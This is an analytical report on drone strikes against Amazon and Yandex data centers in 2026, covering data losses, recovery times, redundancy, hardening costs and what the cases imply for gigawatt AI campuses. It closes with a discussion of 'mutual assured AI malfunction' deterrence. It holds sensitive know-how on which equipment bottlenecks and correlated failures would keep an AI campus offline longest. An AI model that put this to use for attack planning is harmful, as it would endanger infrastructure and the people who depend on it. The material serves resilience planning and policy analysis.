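| Date in the UAE | Time since the first strike | Amazon's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Under 2 hours | Multiple hours |
| March 2 | 12 hours | None |
| March 2 | 26 hours | At least a day |
| April 30 | 60 days | Several months |
| September 15 | 198 days | No date, but another update "in the coming months" |

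Amazon's staff made the early estimates while they were still assessing the damage, and those estimates mostly concerned power and network connections. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, called the damage at the Gulf sites moderate, which now looks too mild.

In Bahrain, only one zone was impaired at first, and customers had several weeks to move. From the second day, Amazon urged them to copy their data to other regions. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by a database company that runs its service on AWS, still listed one Bahrain zone as impaired on March 25. A day later, its customers' databases there could no longer be changed or relied on. On April 1, MongoDB reported that the databases had stopped working and that nobody could move them or restore them from backups.

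Amazon says its Bahrain region became unavailable after a second zone was disrupted in April. Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reports that Iranian drones struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again that month. Judging by MongoDB's log, serious problems seem to have begun a few days earlier. On either account, customers had about a month between the first damage and the loss of the region. Amazon says most had moved by then.

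On September 15 Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region. Amazon said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, even those that keep copies in several zones. The Bahrain loss extends to a whole region, so Amazon's statement covers more than the Council on Foreign Relations' description of data held exclusively at two facilities.

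Amazon was still trying to recover data from the other two UAE zones. One was heavily damaged in March, when the other was operating normally. By September Amazon listed both as affected, without explaining what had changed.

A power failure doesn't normally erase data stored on drives. If Amazon could not recover the data after six months, fire, water or structural damage had probably ruined some of the first zone's storage equipment or made it impossible to reach. Amazon has not published how many servers it lost.

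In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, Amazon still listed most services in its UAE and Bahrain regions as disrupted. By comparison, its log shows that engineers took less than six hours to fix an equipment-management fault in a Tokyo zone that month. Amazon says it is replacing the damaged infrastructure in the UAE and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027, but it has not said when either region will work normally again.

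Most customers recovered by restoring backups or copying their data to other regions. MongoDB customers with copies outside the damaged zones saw little or no disruption. For these customers, restoration time depended much more on how well they had prepared and how quickly they could move than on the time needed to rebuild Amazon's sites.

### Three Yandex sites in four days

Yandex runs Russia's best-known search engine, along with email, maps, taxis, deliveries, payments and a cloud service with about 64,000 customers. Between October 8 and 11, Ukrainian drones hit three of its six data centers. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that the Sasovo and Vladimir sites shut down completely and that the strikes disabled several modules, or sections, of the Kaluga site.

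The Sasovo strike started a fire but injured nobody, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). The strike disrupted the websites of Russian Railways, the mobile operator MegaFon and several news organizations. After the Kaluga strike, Yandex said it was very difficult to estimate when the equipment would be running again.

After the Vladimir strike, Russia's agricultural regulator put two federal information systems into emergency mode, one for veterinary oversight and the other for tracking pesticides. The regulator linked the trouble to a power outage in the Vladimir region, so it is unclear how much of the shutdown came from damage to the data center and how much from the loss of its electricity supply.

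Yandex Pay users couldn't transfer or withdraw money, and taxi drivers and couriers couldn't cash out their earnings. Some people couldn't get refunds for canceled concerts because confirmation codes never reached their Yandex email. The Insider found effects in at least six countries.

These outages didn't always involve lost records. Yandex said copies of its payment customers' account records remained at other sites, even while some users couldn't see their balances. Customers also need working servers and network connections to use their accounts, so having copies of the data elsewhere is only part of a recovery.

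### How Yandex restored its services

Yandex still had three undamaged data centers, and it arranged for three rival cloud companies to take on affected customers more quickly. Spare capacity remained tight. On October 11, Yandex's main computing service was only partly available, some customer databases were still failing, and the company was restricting requests for more computing resources. Search, maps, taxis and email were coming back gradually, though some functions were still limited.

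By October 29, three weeks after the first strike, the company had restored the key functions of all its services, according to the Russian business daily Vedomosti. But The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) reported on November 10 that engineers were still restoring the remaining services.

The damaged sites were likely to take much longer. An industry source told the newspaper Kommersant, according to The Insider, that replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive. Others in the market thought it would be nearly impossible to get a large volume of servers before the end of 2026. To replace its losses sooner, Yandex would have to buy through several channels, including some abroad.

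The six-month estimate comes from people outside Yandex and refers to lead time, not restoration time. The sources don't say whether the losses include large transformers or chillers, so the estimate can't be compared directly with lead times for that equipment.

Yandex restored most of its services well before it could have rebuilt the three sites, because it could run those services on equipment elsewhere. The strikes still had a lasting effect on the business. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

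### The data that Yandex lost

On November 10 Yandex said that it had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud and could not recover the other 2.84 percent, because equipment was critically damaged and its platform had no backups of that data. The company said that customers who had used its cloud backup tools had lost no data.

Meduza estimates from Yandex's 2025 results that customers may have lost around 100,000 terabytes, spread over tens of millions of files. That would be about 50,000 times the size of the weights of a trillion-parameter AI model. Meduza treats the percentage as a share of all customer data in Yandex's cloud, but The Moscow Times describes it as a share of the data affected by the strikes, which would make the total loss smaller.

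Losing even a small percentage of the stored data can mean losing everything a particular customer had, such as a company's only database. Yandex has not said how many customers lost data or how important that data was.

Ordinary users of Yandex Disk, the company's file storage service, did better than its cloud customers. On December 2 Vedomosti reported that Yandex had restored access to 99.99 percent of the files on Disk. This is probably because Yandex itself kept copies of Disk files, while cloud customers had to arrange their own backups. Yandex has since turned backups on by default in its cloud, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026).

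Amazon and Yandex lost data for a similar reason. The surviving copies were outside the damaged zone, region or storage system, and customers without such a copy depended on the recovery of the original equipment. The Bahrain case also shows that copies in a neighboring zone may not be enough if a war damages several zones.

### Yandex's three supercomputers

Of these cases, Yandex's AI supercomputers come closest to an AI campus. All three, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, were at the data centers Ukraine struck. They run on Nvidia A100 chips, which are several generations old. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the strikes to set back Russian AI efforts further, partly because Russia can't easily replace American chips.

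On October 12 The Insider reported that it was unclear whether Yandex's three supercomputers had survived. EconoTimes' *Yandex Says Three Supercomputers Survived Data Center Attacks* (2026) reports that two weeks later, Yandex said all three were undamaged and had been moved to safer sites. The company planned to use them again for its services and for training language models once they were back online. Meduza confirms the move but doesn't describe the machines' condition, so the claim that they were undamaged relies on Yandex's own statement.

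If Yandex is right, the machines were disabled but not destroyed. They were still offline on October 26, more than two weeks after the last of the three strikes. Yandex also says that other equipment at the struck sites suffered critical damage. A strike can therefore ruin some of a site's computers and leave others usable.

Yandex also showed that an operator can relocate AI chips during a war, at least on a small scale. The three machines can together perform 50.36 petaflops, or about 50 quadrillion calculations a second. An A100 chip performs at most 19.5 trillion a second at the precision normally used to rank supercomputers, so the machines must contain at least about 2,600 of these chips. They probably contain a few thousand, while a gigawatt campus has around 400,000 newer GPUs.

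Yandex moved a few thousand chips within 18 days of the first strike. A gigawatt campus would have over a hundred times as many, and its chips would need a site with liquid cooling, while A100 servers can usually run on air cooling.

### Other strikes in Iran, Ukraine and Russia

On March 11 a strike hit a data center in Tehran linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary records for Iran's army and its Revolutionary Guard. CSIS reports that the strike disrupted military salary payments and cites the Jerusalem Post's report that online banking stopped working, at least temporarily. Data centers that hold such records can matter to a war effort even if they have little computing power.

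Russia has struck data centers in Ukraine, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes Ukraine's attacks on Yandex as retaliation. In the week after those attacks, Ukraine also hit a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building. An unfinished site has no customers to cut off and may not have received its servers yet, so the main loss is likely to be construction work and time. Attacks on Russian data centers continued into November, according to the Russian news agency FederalPress.

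The nine strikes described individually here are three on Amazon's sites in early March and another in April, one in Tehran, three on Yandex and one on Sberbank. The real total is higher because this count leaves out the strikes in Ukraine and the later ones in Russia.

### Applying these cases to a gigawatt campus

None of these strikes hit a gigawatt AI campus. The only two campuses above a gigawatt in Epoch AI's ranking are in the United States. Yandex's Kaluga site is rated at 63 megawatts, about a sixteenth of a gigawatt. Stargate UAE, the planned campus that Iran has threatened, would be much closer to a gigawatt.

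Size affects some of the lessons more than others. Firefighters may cut the power to a building of any size, and water can ruin servers in a large hall as easily as in a small one. But suppliers who could re-equip one damaged hall within months might need much longer to re-equip eight buildings.

Recovery also depended on having somewhere else to run the work. Amazon has 39 regions, and a typical Gulf customer needed only a tiny share of the capacity in any of them. Yandex lost the use of two whole sites and part of a third, and even with help from competitors it had to ration its remaining capacity. A gigawatt campus would have about 6 percent of the IT power at the 99 sites Epoch AI covers, so its owner might have nowhere else to continue a large training run.

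Most of the struck sites served cloud customers, so journalists could follow the damage through failed payments and unavailable taxis. The loss of a training campus would be much less visible. Public reports may therefore cover the loss of everyday services better than the loss of AI computing.

Most of what is known comes from the data centers' owners. Amazon initially described a "localized power issue" in its log. It first mentioned the fire after five hours and drones after about a day and a half. On March 3 the company moved its updates to private messages for affected customers, and its next public update on the two regions came 58 days later. MongoDB's log helps to fill that gap, but it also needs careful reading, because in September MongoDB marked the incident as resolved to tidy up its status page while stating that the problem was still going on.

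Owners have reasons to reassure customers and investors, and during a war they may also want to hide the extent of the damage from the enemy. Still, Amazon and Yandex both admitted to permanent data losses, and those admissions have some credibility because such losses are embarrassing for a cloud provider. Yandex's good news about its supercomputers deserves more caution, because nobody else has publicly confirmed it.

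The attackers' claims aren't a reliable substitute. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim. Ukraine's president suggested that the strikes on Yandex had reduced the activity of automated social media accounts, but others soon disputed this.

The recovery times also include delays that had little to do with repairs. Crews in the Gulf had to wait for local authorities and avoid further danger, and a second round of damage in Bahrain undid some of the work to keep that region running. As late as October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed. An owner facing that threat might reasonably put off installing expensive new equipment, even if it were available. Recovery times in the Gulf may therefore overstate how long the repairs would take in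 peacetime.

The most serious gap for planning a gigawatt campus is that neither Amazon nor Yandex has published how many transformers, generators, chillers or servers it lost, which of them it could repair, or which part delayed repairs. The strikes show that damage to several sites can last for months and that some hardware may survive it. They don't provide a measured restoration time for any of the main support systems, so peacetime lead times and repair records remain better evidence of how long those systems take to restore.

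## How layout, redundancy and spares change the outcome

Spare equipment protects a campus well against breakdowns, which usually affect one machine at a time. A fire or an armed attack can disable the working machines and their spares at once, so the distance between units can matter more than their number. Several operators began changing their designs after the strikes of 2026, but the cost of protecting a gigawatt campus is still unknown.

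### Independent and common-cause failures

Suppose a cooling plant has five identical units and needs four of them to carry its load. Each unit works 99 percent of the time, and the units fail for unrelated reasons. The plant can carry the load if all five work or if only one is down:

All five working: 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.951

One down: 5 × 0.99⁴ × 0.01 ≈ 0.048

Total: 0.951 + 0.048 ≈ 0.999

The second line includes a factor of five because any of the units could be the one that is down. The plant is available about 99.9 percent of the time, so it falls short for around nine hours a year. With four units and no spare, it would be available 96.1 percent of the time and fall short for two weeks a year.

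Now add a 1 percent chance, at any given time, that a single event has disabled all five units:

0.99 × 0.999 ≈ 0.989

Availability falls to 98.9 percent, or about four days of shortfall in an average year. A sixth unit in the same place would raise it only to about 99.0 percent, and no number of extra units could bring it above that. If the operator instead moved the units far enough apart to cut the chance of losing them all to 0.1 percent, availability would rise to 99.8 percent.

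The four days are an average and would not be lost every year. One year-long outage in a century would give the same figure. For rare events, the share of time lost is roughly the annual chance of the event multiplied by the length of the outage in years. A 1 percent annual chance of a two-year outage therefore means losing about 2 percent of the campus's working time. If spare equipment shortened the outage to two months, the loss would fall to about 0.17 percent. Separating equipment also reduces the expected loss, because it makes it less likely that everything fails at once.

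AWS's *REL10-BP01 Deploy the workload to multiple locations* warns that the calculated benefits of redundant components hold only if the components fail independently. Amazon keeps its availability zones apart for this reason. AWS's *Availability Zones* gives examples of events that should not affect two zones at once, including power failures, water disruption, earthquakes, fires, tornadoes and floods. The examples do not include attacks, which can be aimed at several places on the same day. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones.

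Yandex had prepared for a smaller loss than it suffered. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, citing BBC News Russian, reports that the company regularly practiced shutting down one of its six data centers and moving the load to the other five. If all six were the same size, surviving the loss of one would take 20 percent more capacity than the work requires, and surviving the loss of three would take 100 percent more. After the third strike, an analyst quoted by Meduza concluded that Yandex's cloud had run out of spare capacity.

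### Central plants, separate plants and grid connections

A campus can have one central cooling plant or a smaller plant for each building. Suppose it has eight buildings that each need four cooling units. A central plant with two spares that can serve any building needs 34 units, while separate plants with one spare each need 40. Separate plants also take up more land, and a building that loses two units can't use another building's spare. But losing one separate plant stops an eighth of the campus, while losing a central plant stops all of it.

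The six extra units would add about 18 percent to the cost of the cooling equipment. Bernstein estimates that cooling costs $1.4 billion per gigawatt, so the units would add roughly $250 million, or 0.7 percent of the cost of the campus.

Operators can also connect neighboring plants with pipes and keep the valves between them closed in normal operation. Opening the valves lets one building use cooling from another. The valves must close reliably, or a leak in one building could drain the loop in the next.

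Designers face a similar choice with power. The hypothetical campus in the section on grid connections needed four 300 MVA transformers, or five with a spare. Two separate substations that could each carry the whole load would need eight in total. At $10 to $20 million per transformer, going from five to eight would add $30 to $60 million, less than 0.2 percent of the price of the campus. The lines and switchgear for the second connection would cost much more, and the grid work could take years.

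A cheaper option is to divide the original four transformers between two substations. Losing one substation would leave 600 MVA, enough to supply about 570 megawatts. A bank might find such a loss unacceptable, but an AI company could keep more than half its chips running.

Two connections offer little extra protection if they run along the same route or start at the same substation. The operator must also be able to move the load between them quickly, which Heathrow could not do.

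### One campus or several

Dividing a gigawatt among several sites limits how much capacity one event can shut down, but it gives the owner more sites to protect. If a war brings a 10 percent chance of a long outage at any one site, an owner with a single campus has a 10 percent chance of losing all its capacity. An owner with four campuses, each a quarter of the size, has a 34 percent chance of losing at least one and a 0.01 percent chance of losing all four, assuming the risks are independent. The average loss is 10 percent of capacity in both cases.

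In a war, the risks to the four campuses would be correlated. Ukraine struck three Yandex sites in four days, and a government that decides to attack one of a company's campuses may well attack the others. The chance of losing all four would therefore be higher than 0.01 percent. Dispersal could also lower the risk to each site if smaller campuses attract less attention, though this effect is hard to estimate.

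A training run that needs all four campuses would stop more often than a run on one. Dispersal therefore helps the owner only if the run can continue without one of them, which requires loosely synchronized methods such as DiLoCo.

Cloud companies keep their sites close together for a different reason, which is to limit delays in copying data between them. Many databases confirm a transaction only after a second site has stored a copy, so each transaction has to wait for a signal to go there and back. Light travels about 200 kilometers through glass fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip between sites 100 kilometers apart takes at least one millisecond. Indirect cable routes and equipment add more.

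Yandex planned a new zone close enough to one of its existing data centers to keep the delay between them under a millisecond, which Puzyrevskiy, in *Infrastructure updates*, presented as an advantage for banks and retailers. The zone opened in early 2026 with 40 megawatts of capacity and its own power supply and network, according to Yandex Cloud (2026). Those separate systems should keep an equipment failure from spreading from one site to the other, but they do less to protect against an attack on the area.

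In the 2010s, the German company T-Systems advised large clients to run important business software in data centers on different tectonic plates. Leonid Konik, editor in chief of the Russian trade site ComNews, describes this advice in *Хоть под землю провались* (2026), a column on protecting data centers from drones. T-Systems had earthquakes in mind, but sites that far apart would also be unlikely to be damaged in the same regional war. A training run that exchanges results every few minutes could tolerate the added delay between distant sites more easily than a payment system could.

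The law can also limit dispersal. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that many government agencies, banks and health care providers must keep their data in their own country. In a small country, this can leave every permitted site exposed to the same war. Training data and model weights may face fewer such rules, though export controls and a company's security policy can still restrict where it keeps them.

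The main costs of these choices differ:

| Choice | Money | Land | Delay | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cooling plant for each building | About 0.7% of the campus cost in the example | More on the same site | Usually small | No effect |
| Second full grid connection | Under 0.2% for transformers, plus lines and switchgear | Room for another substation | Possibly years | No effect |
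| Several linked campuses | Duplicate substations, staff, security and spares | More in total, in smaller plots | Depends on where power is available | Slower, or dependent on looser training methods |

Dispersal may even save time where no single location can get a gigawatt from the grid. An owner might get four 250-megawatt connections sooner than a single one-gigawatt connection, although each site would need its own permits and studies.

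### Spares and standard parts

The evidence for spares comes mostly from accidents and peacetime exercises. At North Hyde, the undamaged standby transformer was back in service in about 26 hours, while the owner expected replacing the burned one to take most of a year. A spare can make the same difference after an attack if it survives. That is a reason to keep some spares away from the equipment they would replace, even though moving a large transformer to the site adds days or weeks.

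A company that uses the same equipment at several campuses can share a few spares among them, but a stock large enough for accidents may be too small for a war, as Yandex's spare capacity was. A company with four campuses and one spare can repair one substation quickly but has to order new equipment for the next.

Standard parts carry their own risk because identical units can all have the same manufacturing defect or software fault, which is another kind of common-cause failure. An operator can reduce this risk by buying from two manufacturers whose units have the same ratings and connections. Spares also need regular tests, because a unit stored for years may not work when a crew installs it.

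### Fire breaks, walls and barriers

Fire breaks are supported by better evidence than most of the other measures. They can be open ground between two units or a wall that resists fire for a given number of hours. The fires at North Hyde and in Strasbourg both damaged what stood next to them. Neither fire was caused by an attack, but the cause of a fire makes little difference to whether a wall can contain it. Fire breaks also protect the campus in peacetime, so the owner can justify them without expecting a war.

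There is less direct evidence that thick walls and roofs protect a data center. Konik describes a Belarusian data center, opened in 2016, whose walls and roof slabs are at least 400 millimeters of concrete, and compares it to a bunker. A commercial customer was willing to pay for such a building years before the strikes, but thickness alone doesn't establish how well it would withstand an attack, which also depends on the type of concrete, the steel inside it, and the doors and other openings.

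Outdoor equipment is harder to enclose. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers need a large flow of outside air, and a solid barrier close to them can trap the hot air they give off. Transformers also release heat, and crews need room to reach them with cranes. A barrier that limits cooling on the hottest days could reduce the campus's capacity every summer.

Russia has tried nets, metal barriers and smoke screens around important sites. In August 2026 the authorities reportedly began installing frames for netting around electrical equipment in Moscow. *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (Antoniuk, 2026) also describes a leaked document in which the oil company Rosneft concluded that many such defenses could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris. A barrier might still reduce the damage, and a substation that loses one transformer instead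 of four is much easier to restore. But the published accounts don't compare protected and unprotected sites, so they don't show how much barriers help.

### Building underground

Data centers already operate in old mines, Cold War bunkers and caves in the United States, China and Europe. Rock and soil protect the halls, and a site inside a mountain may need less new construction than one on flat ground to get the same protection.

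A gigawatt campus would be harder to put underground because of its size and heat. The main buildings at Abilene take up about a tenth of its 3.5 square kilometers, so an underground version might need some 350,000 square meters of floor space, or less with denser racks. Nearly a gigawatt of heat would still have to reach the outside air, so the coolers would stay on the surface, along with the power lines and probably much of the substation.

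Underground halls would protect the chips better than the support systems. An attack that might have destroyed an ordinary campus could leave an underground one without power or cooling but with its chips intact. This is a large benefit, since servers and network equipment make up about two thirds of the cost. Building underground would do little to shorten an outage caused by the loss of a substation.

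### Design changes after the strikes

The largest reported redesign is in the United Arab Emirates, where the Emirati company G42 is leading a planned five-gigawatt campus. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt project costing $30 billion. Reuters reported in September that officials were revising the plan and that the later phases would probably go to several sites around the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). The first phase is expected to continue at its current site, with added protection against air attacks.

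Measures under discussion include underground halls, blast-resistant concrete, air defenses, and more backup power and cooling. Officials are also considering sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military records. Together, these would protect the chips and some of the support systems.

The report relies on six unnamed people, and Reuters could not determine whether the new plan was close to final or how it would affect costs and schedules. The Next Web said in its own article that it had not independently confirmed the plan (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*). G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details for security and resilience. Both accounts could be true, because the first phase can go ahead while officials reconsider the rest.

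Yandex has moved faster, with smaller sites. By November it was spreading its cloud capacity over new independent locations in several Russian regions, and ServerNews reported that their number was still growing. Tom's Hardware called the new zones secret in the headline of *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. At the end of November, Yandex Cloud's *Availability zones* said only that the company had several zones in its data centers, not where they were.

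A small cloud site is easier to keep secret than a gigawatt campus, which needs power lines, permits and years of construction that satellites can see. In April, Iran's armed forces published a map that purported to show the previously undisclosed site of Stargate UAE, and two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters.

Other Russian operators have concentrated on protecting the equipment outside their buildings. Nikita Tsaplin, head of the hosting company RUVDS, told the newspaper Kommersant that some data centers had begun to strengthen this protection before the attacks on Yandex. The Insider reports that more operators bought protective equipment after the attacks and expected to pass the cost on to customers, but they gave no figures.

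Customers and the state have also pushed for data centers to be protected against attack. In July VSK, one of Russia's largest car insurers, no longer considered the industry's Tier III rating enough when choosing a data center and also asked for drone resistance, according to CNews. A Tier III site has enough redundancy for staff to maintain any unit without a shutdown, but the rating doesn't require the building to withstand an attack. In August President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it. Russian media reported that the rules were already affecting data centers that serve agencies and banks.

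On October 10, between the second and third strikes, Yandex also added drone and missile attacks to the events that release it from liability under its contracts. Meduza takes this as evidence that the company had not anticipated such attacks when it designed its data centers. The new clause leaves more of the loss with customers, who may then have to pay for copies elsewhere.

### Whether hardening is worth its cost

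Supporters of hardening point to the value concentrated in a single campus. Vogt and Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute, argue that the largest campuses put enormous economic and military value into a few fixed sites, so defense planners need to consider how to protect them. Rajic's 2026 CSIS commentary, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, also urges policymakers to consider physical protection. A single 150-megawatt building can hold $4 billion of racks, and a wall that keeps a fire from reaching the next building could save another $4 billion. Daniel Benaim, a former US official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that hardening is "vitally necessary" in the Gulf, where governments also have to reassure investors.

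One argument against hardening is that campuses are large and much of their equipment has to stay outdoors. Strong halls are of little use if the substation is out of service for two years, and enclosing several square kilometers would be extremely expensive. The same money might buy spare transformers or a second site. Location also offers some protection. Vogt and Kollars note that most data centers serving the United States and China will be inside those countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks.

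A rough calculation shows that whether hardening is worth the money depends on how likely an attack is. Suppose hardening adds 5 percent, or $2 billion, to the cost of a $40 billion campus, and a year's outage would lose about $11 billion in revenue. Even if the hardening always worked, it would pay for itself only if the chance of such an outage over the life of the campus were above 18 percent. If it also saved $26 billion of servers and network equipment, the threshold would fall to about 5 percent. But if the work delayed the opening by two months, the lost revenue would nearly double the cost of hardening, and the thresholds would rise to around 35 and 10 percent.

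The 5 percent is hypothetical, and the figure could be much higher for underground halls. Still, an owner in the Gulf could reasonably expect a risk above the lower threshold, while an owner in the middle of the United States probably would not. Fire breaks, separate cooling plants, spares and practiced switching are easier to justify in both places because they cost relatively little and also help with accidents.

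Few companies could provide their own air defense. Alexei Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security company Positive Technologies, told the state broadcaster Vesti that data centers need protection as much as oil refineries do (*ЦОДы под прицелом*, 2026). But he said that Russia only recently began to let private companies buy air-defense systems, and that these companies have no specialists to run them. Dispersing a campus makes air defense harder, since a government would have to defend five sites instead of one or leave some of them uncovered.

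An owner also counts only its own losses, and it has less reason to pay for protection if its contracts exclude attacks. A government may value keeping the campus running more than the owner does, especially if its armed forces or public services depend on it. Governments that want more hardening than owners will buy would have to require it, as Russia has begun to do, or pay for part of it.

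## Disabled or destroyed: time to recover and the effect on AI development

A damaged campus can run at full power only when every system its chips need is working again, so the slowest repair determines the recovery time. Spares, temporary equipment and relocation can shorten that time, sometimes by years. The effect on a country's AI development is harder to judge, because companies can move their most important work to other sites and keep building new ones. In a 2026 model of attacks on computing capacity, even very large losses delay AI development by only a few years.

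### The slowest necessary step

Suppose a fire destroys a campus's large transformers, its main switchgear and half its chillers, and the owner orders replacements on the first day. The transformers arrive after 30 months, the switchgear after 10 and the chillers after 8, and crews need two more months to install and test each. Because the waits overlap, the campus is back at full power after 32 months, rather than the 54 it would take to order and install the items one after another.

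If the owner stores matching spare transformers at another site and can install them in three months, the transformers are ready 29 months sooner. The campus restarts only 20 months sooner, because it still has to wait a year for switchgear. Spare switchgear would bring full power forward by just two more months, because the chillers would then arrive last. It would still be worth having, because the surviving half of the chillers could cool about half the chips in the meantime.

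Moving the chips to another site avoids all of these waits, because the chips can restart as soon as that site has power and cooling for them. Restoration therefore takes as long as the slowest on-site repair or the move, whichever is shorter.

Lead times and substitutes vary widely between classes of equipment:

| Equipment | Wait for new equipment | What can shorten the outage |
|---|---|---|
| Large gas turbines | About 5 years | A grid connection, or several smaller turbines |
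| Large transformers | 2 to 4 years | A matching spare, repair of the old unit, mobile units for part of the load |
| Large diesel generators | 8 to 28 weeks in a 2025 estimate, 100 to 105 weeks in a 2026 one | Rented generators, running fewer chips |
| Switchgear | About 10 months | Other circuits that can carry the load |
| Chillers and cooling towers | 5 to 10 months | Rented chillers, cold weather, running fewer chips |
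| AI chips | Depends on whose orders the manufacturer fills first | Chips meant for another site, rented computing |
| Fiber between buildings | Days, with cable in stock | Other cable routes |

A long lead time matters only if the campus can't run without the part. Losing a gas turbine may have no effect on a campus with a strong grid connection, but a campus with a weak connection or none could lose part of its power supply for years. The lead times in the table are based on orders of ordinary size, and replacing hundreds of units at once could take much longer.

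### Why the hardest part to replace keeps changing

Before the pandemic, large transformers arrived almost as quickly as switchgear and chillers do now. Transformers then became planners' biggest worry, but planners now worry more about large gas turbines. The two estimates for diesel generators differ partly because they cover different models and regions, but the difference also suggests that a part that seemed easy to buy can quickly become scarce.

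The order could change again by 2028, when new transformer factories should be running in the United States. A shortage of computer memory or a war that interrupted chip production could make chips the slowest item to replace. An owner who bought spares based on a 2019 ranking would have prepared for the wrong shortage, so the ranking needs regular review.

Scarcity also means that a destroyed hall can sometimes restart before a disabled one. Suppose a company loses the chips at one campus and the transformers at another. If it can redirect a shipment of new chips within six months, the first campus might restart about two years before the second. Losing the chips would still cost far more than losing the transformers, and redirecting the shipment would delay another site.

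### Counting the loss in gigawatt-months

One way to compare outages is to multiply the idle capacity by the time it stays idle. A one-gigawatt campus that is out of service for twelve months loses 12 gigawatt-months of computing. If its owner has the chips running elsewhere after four months, the loss is 4 gigawatt-months, even though the campus stays closed for the full year. Moving all the racks at the hypothetical rate of 50 a day would also take roughly four months.

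Partial recoveries fall between these two figures:

| What the owner manages | Calculation | Loss in gigawatt-months |
|---|---|---|
| No computing for 12 months | 1 × 12 | 12 |
| Temporary power for a quarter of the chips after 2 months | 2 + 0.75 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Half the chips running elsewhere after 4 months | 4 + 0.5 × 8 | 8 |
| All the chips running elsewhere after 4 months | 1 × 4 | 4 |

Relocation saves this much only if the other site has power and cooling that would otherwise go unused. If the moved chips take the place of new ones, the new ones stay in a warehouse. Moving racks makes the most sense when chips are scarcer than sites ready to run them.

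Losing 12 gigawatt-months would remove around 6 percent of a year's computing across the 99 sites in Epoch AI's data, and losing 4 would remove about 2 percent. A company with four gigawatts would lose a quarter of its annual computing in the first case and a twelfth in the second.

A project's delay can be much shorter than the outage. For example, a training run might need a full gigawatt for three months. If the campus fails on the first day and the company can free half a gigawatt elsewhere, the run takes six months, assuming it is as efficient at the new site. The model is then only three months late, even if the campus is closed for a year. The company has to give up other uses of that half gigawatt, such as experiments, a second model or computing for its customers.

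Gigawatt-months leave out important differences between losses. A gigawatt of new chips does more work than a gigawatt of old ones, and a month lost just before a product launch may hurt more than a month lost at another time. The measure also doesn't record whether the chips survived. A disabled campus and a destroyed one can each lose 12 gigawatt-months, but the owner of the destroyed campus also has to buy new servers.

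### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Since 2025, strategists have debated a larger claim, that the threat of sabotage could restrain a country's whole AI effort. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed it that year and called it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

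Their argument begins with superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A country that alone had such a system might quickly develop new weapons and even find a way around its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on a promise not to, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished, beginning with covert or limited steps and going further if those failed. A government that expected this would have less reason to try for dominance.

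The argument for deterrence holds only if AI projects are easy to disrupt. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they are, because leading developers depend on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers that are too large and hot to put underground easily. It adds that the chip supply chain is fragile and that security at most AI companies is lax. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a company in a race would rather spend on AI.

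The evidence on components supports part of this claim, since losing one system can idle a campus for years. But stopping one campus is much easier than stopping a national project, because work can move to other sites, as it did for Amazon's customers and Yandex.

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, however, a state threatens to act before its rival's AI project succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They regard MAIM as a temporary arrangement that should hold for some years, until governments can verify each other's AI work through inspections and other checks.

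Some of the debate has mixed up a forecast with a recommendation. The forecast is that rivals will threaten each other's projects whatever anyone advises. The recommendation is that governments should accept this and make it more stable. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, separates the two and estimates how likely the forecast is to come true. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the country making threats. The estimate has three steps:

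- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (70 percent).
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- If both happen, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that these dynamics will slow AI development by at least six months. The three inputs to this estimate are personal judgments. Lowering each by ten percentage points reduces the estimate to 15 percent, and raising each by ten increases it to 39 percent.

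### Objections about red lines and visibility

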